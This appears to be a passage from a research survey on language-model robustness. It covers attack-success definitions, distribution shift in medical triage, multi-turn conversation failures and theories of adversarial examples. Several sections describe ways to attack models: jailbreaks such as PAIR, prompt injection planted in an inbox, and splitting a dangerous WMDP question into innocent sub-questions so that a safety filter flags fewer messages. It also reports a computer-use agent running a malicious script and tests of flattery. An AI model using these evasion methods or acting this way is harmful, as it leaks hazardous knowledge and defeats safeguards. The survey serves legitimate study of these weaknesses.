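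| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues found no attacker who would have to give up if the changes to the input were visible. For example, pirates who stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate it.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether robustness within the limit carried over to changes outside it. Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained a classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and nobody had broken it within its limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier had no robustness. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors. An attacker needed a median of six tries to find one, and didn't need to know anything about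 the model.

An attacker can succeed by submitting unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and point out that a defence makes the attack easier if it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The leading robust network on CIFAR-10, for example, mislabels slightly more of these images than the ordinary network does.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about this and explained why in a separate passage. He thinks security depends mainly on how easily an attacker can find and reuse an error, which gradient attacks make very easy. How much ordinary accuracy to give up should then depend on how often attackers are present. For one defence, the paper reproduces a calculation in which the trade is worthwhile only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

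A user who attempts a jailbreak belongs in the bottom row of the table. In this respect, the attacker in research on chat models is more realistic than the attacker in most research on images was.

### Harm as a criterion

The other half of the definition, the test for forbidden text, is now the difficult part. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used a list of words, and chose toxic language as their target mainly because a program could detect it. They called this definition extremely simplistic. A word list would miss polite instructions for a crime and flag a historian quoting a slur. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, add that people's ideas of harm vary with many factors, including culture, education and age.

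Researchers now mostly use a judge model to decide whether an answer counts as a failure. Rando and colleagues consider this circular, because how one language model classifies harm then determines whether another has failed. Human judges aren't always better, since someone who isn't an expert can't easily tell whether a set of instructions for a bomb would work.

Rando and colleagues examine six areas of research on attacking and defending models, and list defining success as a problem in all six. One area is unlearning, which originally meant removing the influence of a single training example, so that the model became indistinguishable from one that had never seen it. Exact methods exist for this. With language models, unlearning has come to mean removing a whole subject, such as bioweapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and no precise line separates the two.

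Schwinn and colleagues (2025) want to separate questions that research on chat models has mixed together. Alignment means that a model behaves as its developer wants, while robustness means that an attacker can't change that behaviour. Suppose a chat model under attack explains how to pick a lock. The attack may have overcome the model's safety training, or the training may never have covered locks, in which case anybody could have got the answer by asking. Trying the plain request first would show which it was, but researchers would still have to judge whether the explanation is harmful, and two groups that disagree about this will report different success rates for the same attack. Image researchers can avoid the problem by reporting accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack separately.

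Schwinn and colleagues therefore propose to break the problem into smaller ones that leave less to interpretation. For example, in an existing dataset described in the 2023 paper by Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, the attacker has to make the model output an exact string. A program can check this without anyone having to agree on a general definition of harm. But developers may tune a defence to the strings in the dataset and leave the model open to other attacks. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues accept that risk for now because simple tests make results easier to compare and harder to get wrong.

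Another option is to keep failure relative to the input. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis, measures how far a small change to the input shifts the model's probabilities for each next token. The thesis proves a bound only for a narrower case, in which a system makes a single decision, such as a verdict on an essay, and the attack is localized. The system's vulnerability $V$ then satisfies

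$$V\le 1-R_{\text{class}},$$

where $R_{\text{class}}$ is the expected probability that the decision stays the same under small changes. But stability isn't safety. A model that gave the same harmful answer to every version of a request would be perfectly stable.

### Is it simpler to forbid an output?

Rando and colleagues discuss the objection that chat models have made the problem easier. An image classifier should answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat, so the right answer depends on the picture. A chat model should not give instructions for building explosives in any context, and preventing one behaviour sounds easier than getting every answer right.

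Such a rule is easier to write down, but a model can satisfy it by refusing every request. Developers want the model to help a chemistry student too, so they still have to decide which answers to allow. An attacker may also be able to get the substance of a forbidden answer without the model producing any forbidden output.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, demonstrate this by splitting a harmful task into innocent questions. A swindler who asks a chat model how to cheat old people out of their savings will probably get a refusal. They could instead ask how banks word their letters and, separately, what older customers worry about. Honest people ask both questions, and neither answer is harmful on its own.

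Glukhov and colleagues use the term "security adversary" for an attacker who needs the model to produce a specific forbidden output. Each attempt by such an attacker either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" wants to learn something and can piece it together from any number of answers. Here success is a matter of degree, which they measure by how much the answers change the attacker's belief. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a dangerous question a probability of $p_0$ before the conversation and $p_1$ after it, the leakage is

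$$p_1\log\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence in the answer from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer. An attacker who asks a model to repeat a text gains nothing by this measure, because they already know the text.

In the experiment, a small language model was the attacker and a larger one was the victim. The small model broke each dangerous question into harmless ones, asked the victim those, and used the replies to answer the original. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the researchers kept only biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. The same filter checked every message between the two models. For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, a jailbreak method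 in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until another complies.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak. Splitting also triggered fewer flags from the filter, 0.34 per attack instead of 1.15. The difference on chemistry questions, 0.48 to 0.32, could have been due to chance. With Llama 8B as the attacker, splitting did clearly better on both subjects. The comparison may put the jailbreak at a disadvantage, because it had to get an answer to the question that the filter was likely to block. Choosing the right option in a test also falls far short of being able to make a weapon.

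The experiment still undermines the objection, because a model could refuse every forbidden request and still leak the knowledge. The objection is stronger for harm contained in a single text, such as a slur. For knowledge, Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that limits leakage must also make the model less useful, since honest users rely on the same facts. Their measure doesn't settle the argument about harm either, because someone still has to decide which knowledge is dangerous.

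### A real problem or a toy one?

Another objection is that the problem looks less well defined only because researchers have stopped simplifying it. They could have studied toy problems for chat models, such as jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, but most chose to study attackers who can type anything. Gilmer and colleagues called for attackers modelled on real ones in 2018, so it would be odd to criticize researchers for studying them now.

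Rando and colleagues reply that attacks are worth studying for two reasons. One is to show that a deployed system is vulnerable, which is valuable even if "harmful" remains vague. The other is scientific understanding, which requires problems precise enough for researchers to measure progress. If researchers can't solve those problems, they have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

Image research gives some support to both sides. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to other problems. The best solutions trained directly on the toy problem and did not carry over. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue, however, that a model that fails within the perturbation limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. A toy problem for chat models would therefore be useful for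 rejecting bad defences, but there is much less reason to expect that solving it would make chat models safe.

The 2026 title overstates the paper's position by claiming that the field is making no progress. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case.

### Whose instruction did the model follow?

Failure in prompt injection can't be defined by output alone. An assistant that forwards an email may be following its user's request or an instruction planted in the inbox, and no list of forbidden outputs can separate the two cases. Whether the output is a failure again depends on the input, specifically on where the instruction came from rather than on the distance between two inputs.

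The success of a prompt injection is often easier to check than the harmfulness of a response. Researchers who plant the instruction know what it was meant to achieve, and a program can check whether, for example, an email was sent. Rando and colleagues agree that the attacker's goal is usually clear and that success is often directly measurable. They still count prompt injection among the badly defined problems because the attacker can write anything, realistic test environments are expensive to build, and many studies simulate the environment and still rely on a judge model.

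Some attacks work without giving the model an instruction. In attacks on judge models, Maloyan distinguishes planted commands from content that merely sways the verdict. Similarly, a shopping assistant could read a seller's false product description and recommend the product. It would have followed only its user's instructions, and whether it has failed depends on how sceptical one expects it to be.

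Harm can also arise when the user is honest and every step looks routine. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) studies computer-use agents, models that operate a computer for someone. In one case, a planning program divided a job into small steps, and the model that carried them out downloaded and ran a malicious script. According to the paper, such models mostly check for harm when they first see a task, and the separate steps hide signs of harm that they would otherwise have noticed.

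*SEAM* (2026), a test for computer-use agents, contains tasks in which nothing the agent reads is harmful on its own. For an instruction $I$ and the screens $o_1,\dots,o_n$ that the agent sees along the way, each task must satisfy

$$\text{harm}(I)=\text{false},\qquad \text{harm}(o_i)=\text{false for every } i,\qquad \text{harm}(I,o_1,\dots,o_n)=\text{true}.$$

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a cake for a guest. One screen mentions the guest's nut allergy, and another lists almonds among the ingredients. Clicking "confirm" is harmful only because of the two facts combined. Each task in SEAM has a twin in which one fact about the object is changed so that the same click is safe. In this example, the twin's cake would contain no nuts. An agent therefore can't pass both tasks by always confirming or always refusing.

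## Why do models behave differently with real users than on curated data?

A model can fail without anyone attacking it. Developers do most of their testing, and much of a chat model's later training, with curated prompts, which someone has written, chosen or cleaned for the purpose. Users send messages that look quite different. This difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use is called distribution shift.

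In *Robustness in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Mishra (2025) distinguish two forms of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input doesn't, as when users misspell a question. In concept shift, the correct answer to the same input changes, as when someone asks who the president is after an election.

### Curated prompts and real messages

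*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a curated test in which chatbots judged how urgently the person in each of 112 written cases needed care. Each case arrived as a single message, which the researchers required to contain all the clinical facts needed for the right answer. This makes the test fair, because missing information can't explain a wrong answer. But a person in a crisis may not know which facts matter, and may leave out the most important one.

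Curated prompts are usually clean, complete and self-contained. Users make spelling mistakes, forget to mention things, change the subject and change their minds, often over many turns. They also respond to what the model has just told them, so the model's answers affect its next inputs.

Real conversations can be very different from curated data. Alpaca, a training set that Stanford researchers released in 2023, contains about 52,000 English instructions that an OpenAI model wrote from 175 human examples. Each is a single turn, and the average instruction is about 20 tokens long. WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, contains about a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who agreed to share them in return for free access. The conversations cover 68 languages, and the average user message is nearly 300 tokens long, probably because some people paste in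 whole documents. WildChat is an imperfect sample of real use, though, because people who want a free chatbot and don't mind being recorded may differ from other users.

Most of the messages that a curated set misses are ordinary ones that the developer didn't expect, such as one from a patient who describes a heart attack as a bad stomach. Some come from people who probe a model without malice, because they are curious about its limits or are paid to find its mistakes. A few come from attackers. The text often doesn't reveal the sender's aim. A person who rephrases a question ten times, for example, may be confused, curious or hostile.

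Ordinary users run into failures by chance, so a developer can estimate the failure rate from a sample of their messages. People who probe or attack a model choose each message based on what has worked so far, which makes their success rate much harder to predict. An attacker will also exploit a failure that a curious user would only post online.

### Image classifiers under natural shift

Image classifiers also do worse on new data that nobody designed to cause errors. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, called ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. The best models on the old set were mostly still the best on the new one, so the progress on ImageNet was real. But the original scores had overstated how well the models would do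 on new photographs.

That same year, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and digital noise, to the original pictures at five strengths. ResNet-50, the ordinarily trained ImageNet network in the leaderboard table, correctly labels about 76% of the original pictures, about 63% of those in ImageNetV2 and about 39% of those in ImageNet-C. Natural shift therefore reduces its accuracy by between a sixth and a half, while an attack that searches for the worst input reduces it to zero.

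An image classifier labels each picture separately, and its labels don't affect which pictures come next, so researchers can measure the effect of natural shift by collecting and labelling new pictures. For chat models, this method works only for the simplest differences between curated and real messages, such as spelling.

### Spelling, tone and layout

In an early study from 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues kept the wording of a task the same and varied only layout details that no reader would care about, such as spacing, capital letters in headings and the punctuation after them. On one task, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between layouts, though the differences were far smaller on most tasks. But researchers had usually compared models using a single layout, and a different choice could have reversed the ranking.

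Medical training data are usually cleaned and structured, and don't reflect real patients very well, Abinitha Gourabathina explains in MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They inserted typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the capitalisation, swapped or removed the patient's gender, and rewrote messages in an anxious or a dramatic tone. They then recorded whether each answer from four models, including GPT-4, told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have something like a laboratory test.

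Random sampling alone can change a chat model's advice. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore measured how often the advice changed between repeated runs on the unaltered message, and subtracted that rate from the rate for altered messages. On average, altering the message changed the advice about managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often than rerunning the original did. A dramatic tone had the largest effect, at 12.9 points.

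Changed advice isn't always worse. Models switched to telling patients to stay at home 4.6 points more often, and the rate of switches that clinicians judged wrong rose by 4.1 points. (MIT News reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to stay at home, but in the paper this is the rate of changes in either direction.) Typos changed the advice 7.0 points more often, but raised the rate of switches to staying at home by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. They seem to have made the advice less consistent without shifting it in either direction. Overall accuracy on these messages hardly changed, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem.

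The weak point is the rewriting. A small model, Llama 3 8B, produced the changes in tone and gender and also sorted the answers into categories. A dramatic tone may suggest a different degree of urgency, and a doctor might then change the advice too.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, checked this by asking ten physicians to judge original and altered cases. No physician saw two versions of the same case. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority on 91.7% of unaltered cases, slightly more than individual physicians did, but its agreement fell by 10.1 points when the tone was dramatic. The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority judgment stayed the same after the alteration. On these cases, averaged over all the alterations, agreement still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller open model. This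 selection guarantees that the physicians look steady, so the result can't show how much steadier they are, but it does show that the models changed their advice in cases where most physicians saw no reason to. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports a similar difference between models and human annotators.

In the 2025 study, altered messages led models to recommend less care. In the 2026 study, however, models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did, and the alterations often made this worse. The evidence that tone affects medical advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms patients in any particular way. Neither study tested current models.

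Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a much smaller effect. They took 60 exam-style cases from an earlier study and rewrote them as a patient might, without adding or removing facts. A clinician checked the rewrites. The models gave acceptable advice in 81.8% of answers to the exam-style prompts and 78.7% of answers to the patient-style prompts. When the patient-style prompts asked for a one-letter answer, the figure rose to 84.4%. The small drop therefore came more from the answer format than from the patient-style wording.

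In a separate test on a case of severe asthma, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. When it had to choose from lettered options for the same case, it picked a less urgent one all 25 times. A gap between two test scores can come from how researchers collect and grade the answers, even when the patient's information is the same. The rewritten messages were also still complete, which real ones often aren't.

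### Instructions spread over several turns

When a user's message is incomplete, the missing facts may arrive later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this. They took 600 instructions from standard tests, covering tasks such as programming, school mathematics and summaries, and split each into pieces that together held the same information. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. A simulated user first asked only how long it would take the boy to be ready for the snowball fight, then added one fact in each later message.

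Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. Their scores fell even though they had several chances to answer, with each conversation ending as soon as they answered correctly. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the drop.

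To find out what had changed, the researchers ran every conversation ten times and scored each run from 0 to 100. For the set of scores $S$ on one instruction, they defined

$$A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S),\qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S).$$

The aptitude $A$ is roughly how well the model does in its good runs, and the unreliability $U$ is the gap between its good and bad runs. Spreading out the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% and more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still do the task, but users could no longer depend on them, because good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

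The models tended to give a complete answer too early, guessing at missing details, and then to build on that answer even when later facts contradicted it. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when the user repeated all the facts in a final message, but it scored 93.0 when it got the full instruction at the start. The model had the same facts in both cases, but in the first its input also included its own earlier attempts. Making its sampling as close to deterministic as possible didn't solve the problem either.

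The simulated user, played by the small model GPT-4o-mini, revealed each task more slowly than real users do. But two models did badly even when Laban and colleagues split instructions into only two pieces. The researchers think real conversations are probably harder, because the simulated user had always supplied all the necessary facts by the end. On the other hand, a real user may object to a wrong answer, whereas the simulated user only supplied the next fact.

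Models from 2026 still have this weakness. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks adapted from Laban and colleagues. In some conversations, the user added clarifications that didn't change the task. In others, the user proposed a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then confirmed or dropped it.

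| What the user did | Accuracy, one message | Accuracy, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Added clarifications that changed nothing | not tested | 51.0% |
| Proposed a change and confirmed it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposed a change and dropped it | 84.2% | 47.4% |

Proposals that the user dropped hurt performance more than ones the user confirmed, even though a dropped proposal should make no difference. Many of the new errors contained the value the user had rejected or replaced, which suggests that the models treated everything the user had mentioned as still applying.

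Some of the overall drop may come from how the researchers built the conversations, since seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% on multi-turn database tasks despite large differences in ability. Programming results varied much more. Spreading out the task lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy only from 96% to 93%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 97% to 88%. But the harmless clarifications reduced Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy to 58%.

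Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, also found that performance held up better in programming. Their scripted users revealed facts, revised them and switched between related tasks over up to seven turns. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics, but only from 86% to 80% on real software problems, a difference of three tasks out of 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost a single task. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, but mainly because it ran out of the actions allowed per turn, so its drop is weak evidence about whether it had understood the user. Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in conversational programming has made models more robust there. If so, training may reduce the weakness. Their method, which trains a model to answer a full conversation as it would answer the same task given in one message, raised average accuracy by 10.8 points across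 four open models.

### The user responds to the model

Scripted users leave out part of what makes a conversation difficult to test. Let $x_t$ be the user's message at turn $t$, $y_t$ the model's answer and $h_{t-1}$ everything that came before. The probability of a whole conversation is then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t\mid h_{t-1})\;p(y_t\mid h_{t-1},x_t),$$

where $u$ describes how the user behaves and $p$ how the model does. A curated test fixes the messages in advance, which removes $u$. In real use, a developer who changes the model also changes the messages it will receive from the second turn onwards. Conversations recorded with last year's model are therefore an imperfect guide to what users will write to this year's.

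*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests current models for undesirable behaviour, such as flattery, by replaying real recorded conversations. At each turn, the model under test replies to the user's latest message, and a judge model checks the reply. Grok-4.7, which had the lowest rate of violations, failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages in another part of the test. Conversations have a higher failure rate partly because each check covers several replies. GPT-6 Astra, which came second, failed 24.0% of all checks on the conversations. Because the user's next message in the recording responds to a different model's answer, the test can't show whether flattery, for example, would have changed what the user wrote.

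Studies with real people avoid this problem. Medical advice is a natural subject for them, since 32% of American adults said in a 2026 poll, reported in *CARE-Bench* (2026), that they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. In a randomised study published the same year, Andrew Bean and colleagues used descriptions of ten medical situations and asked 1,298 members of the public what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

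When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, while participants with a model did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

The medical knowledge was evidently in the models, but it didn't reach the users. According to a later revision of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), Bean's team found that this happened because participants and models exchanged incomplete information and participants had difficulty using the models' suggestions. Medical training doesn't necessarily help. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which access to a language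 model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, even though the model did well alone.

Bean's participants imagined symptoms rather than feeling them, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may ask better questions. Bean's team also replaced the participants with simulated patients, and the simulations did not predict the failures with real people. This is a reason to be cautious about results from simulated users, including those of Laban and colleagues.

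*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison for multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In the main study, 650 people answered questions from a set of 396 after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but the difference shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used the models. A model's accuracy on a question without a user was also a poor predictor of how often people got that question right with its help. The correlation was about 0.45. If users had made no difference, it would have been at least 0.88, even allowing for chance variation.

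Users had two effects that partly cancelled out. They left out parts of the question, which hurt the stronger model more, but they also caught some mistakes, and the weaker model made more mistakes. So a curated test can underestimate or overestimate a model. When the researchers let the models answer freely instead of with a single letter, the average difference between accuracy with and without users fell from 21 points to 10.

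### People who try to fool a model

Ordinary users find failures by accident. Researchers can also pay people to look for them and build a test set from the inputs those people write. In 2019 Yixin Nie and colleagues did this for the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each writer received a short passage and one of these three labels, and wrote a sentence that fit the label. The writer saw the model's answer at once and could keep trying until the model was wrong. Other people then checked that the sentence fit the label.

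The result, Adversarial NLI, came from three rounds. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had writers attack that one. The stronger models were harder to fool. About 18% of the sentences in the first round fooled the model and passed the check, and about 8% did in the second. A model called RoBERTa, trained on the examples from all three rounds, scored about 91% on a standard test of the task and about 44% on the test set from the third round, where guessing would score 33%.

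That 44% exaggerates the weakness, because the test set contains only sentences that had already fooled a very similar model. But the sentences are natural and their labels are reliable, whereas automatic word swaps often produce unnatural sentences with unreliable labels, as the surveys of altered film reviews showed. In 2021, Douwe Kiela and colleagues turned the method into a website, Dynabench, and extended it to questions about a text, the tone of reviews and hate speech. They wanted the tests to keep changing, because a fixed set of adversarial examples soon becomes another curated test. A newer model may do well on it because nobody chose the examples to exploit that model's weaknesses.

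### How much does a clean test rule out?

Suppose that a developer tests a model on 3,000 prompts and finds no failures. If the model fails on a fraction $p$ of all prompts, and the test prompts are a random sample of them, the probability of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^{3000}.$$

For $p=0.001$ this is about 5%. The test rules out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones. For a test of $n$ prompts, the upper limit is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

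If the model has 10 million conversations a day, each with one prompt, a 0.1% limit on the failure rate means that as many as 10,000 of them could include a failure. With five prompts per conversation, each with the same independent risk, the number rises to almost 50,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure in 10 million prompts, the developer would need about 30 million test prompts without a failure, or some way of forecasting rare failures from a smaller test.

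The calculation also depends on the prompts being independent. If the developer made all 3,000 by filling in 100 templates, and each template usually works every time or fails every time, the effective sample size is closer to 100. The upper limit is then about 3% rather than 0.1%.

The limit no longer holds if users differ from the test set. Suppose 1% of conversations are of a kind the test left out, such as those in a language nobody on the team speaks, and the model fails in a fifth of them. Those failures alone would affect 0.2% of all conversations, or 20,000 a day, even though the test found no failures. Adding more prompts like those already in the test would make the developer more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

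People who search for failures depart even further from random sampling. They focus on the prompts most likely to work, including those that exploit any gaps left by safety training, and they share what they find. A prompt that reliably makes the model fail hardly affects the failure rate in a random sample if ordinary users would send it only once in a billion conversations. But if 1,000 people copy it from a website and send it in a single day, it causes 1,000 failures.

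## Do language models fail for the same reasons as image classifiers?

Remedies that work for image classifiers have a good chance of working for chat models if both fail for the same reasons, but they may not address the cause if the reasons differ. Researchers have proposed several explanations for each kind of model, and these explanations lead to different predictions.

### Many small effects adding up

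Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks fail on adversarial examples because they behave too much like a weighted sum. After Szegedy's team found such examples in deep networks, researchers had speculated the opposite, that the networks were too complicated, with tiny pockets of error scattered among the correct answers.

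In a weighted sum, as in the cat classifier, small changes to every value add up. The more values there are, the more the sum can change, as long as the weights don't shrink to compensate. Deep networks should have the same weakness, because designers make them easier to train by building them largely from nearly linear parts.

If this is right, very simple models should be vulnerable too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. This kind of model turns a weighted sum into a probability. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% when the attacker could change each pixel by a quarter of its range, which leaves the digits readable.

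Models trained for the same task should also share errors, because they learn similar weights. When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The deep network and an RBF network agreed 54.3% of the time. An RBF network is much less linear, and responds only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the linear explanation assumes that a picture and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests this more directly and reports that they lie on different pieces. It also reports that a path in the direction of a one-step gradient attack crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the explanation, but small effects may still add up, because a path can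 cross many pieces and lead steadily towards a wrong label.

Near-linearity doesn't make failure inevitable either. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network on one-step attacks, its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Useful patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the training data. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that helps predict the label, even one too faint for people to see. An attacker can then change the faint pattern without altering what people see in the image.

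They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes, written as $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the correct label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 .$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the attacker makes the worst permitted change $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{d}\, y f(x+d)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

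Useful features that fail this second condition are called "non-robust". For example, a cat's ears might be a robust feature, and a faint texture in its fur a non-robust one.

To find out whether such features exist, the researchers trained a network on pictures that all seemed mislabelled to a person. For example, they slightly altered a picture of a dog until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set and tested the newly trained network on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

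| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the more convincing test, even though its scores are lower, because a network that relies on the visible animal will do worse than guessing. If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", for example, that network will call an ordinary dog a cat. The new network must have learned from the slight alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered pictures.

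The explanation also predicts that a network should become more robust if its training data lack non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these pictures produced a fairly robust network. A network that gives up useful features should usually lose some accuracy, which fits the lower accuracy of the robust models in Bunzel's comparison.

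Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not all adversarial images exploit useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't, so a network trained on them learns nothing that applies to ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in the way natural features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

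The reading models that Jia and Liang tested relied on something similar in text. A sentence that shares most of its words with a question often contains the answer, so the overlap is useful, but an attacker can easily fake it. People can see the overlap too, but they don't treat it as proof that the sentence answers the question.

It is less clear whether language models also use patterns that people can't perceive. The equivalent experiment would train a model on altered texts with the wrong labels and test it on ordinary ones. The result would be weak evidence unless the altered texts kept their original meaning, which many word-swap attacks failed to ensure.

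### An input much larger than the output

An attacker who may change each value in an ImageNet picture by up to 8 steps in either direction has 17 options for most of the 150,528 values, which gives about 615,000 bits of control. The classifier's output, one of 1,000 labels, carries only about 10 bits. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, proposes that this mismatch is a key reason why image classifiers are vulnerable. Because there are so many ways to change a picture and so few labels, a region with a different label is probably close to any given picture. If there were more possible outputs than possible changes to the picture, the attacker could not reach them all.

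This is easier to test in language models because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token takes about 15.6 bits to specify, so there are roughly $2^{16{,}000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

Fort attacked activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. He altered those of the first $a$ tokens, just after the model had converted them into embeddings, and used gradients to look for alterations that forced the model to continue with an exact sequence of randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence he could force half the time, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number of tokens whose activations he controlled:

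$$t_{\max}=\kappa a .$$

If a token has $d$ activations of $p$ bits each, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the number of input bits needed to control one output bit is

$$\chi=\frac{dp}{\kappa\log_2 V}.$$

In Pythia 1.4B, for example, one token has 2,048 activations of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Changing these activations controlled about 128 output tokens, or 2,006 bits, so the ratio of activation bits to output bits was about 16 to 1. If the dimension explanation is right, this ratio should be similar for different models.

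| Model | Activations per token, $d$ | Output tokens controlled per input token, $\kappa$ | Input bits per output bit, $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories 33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

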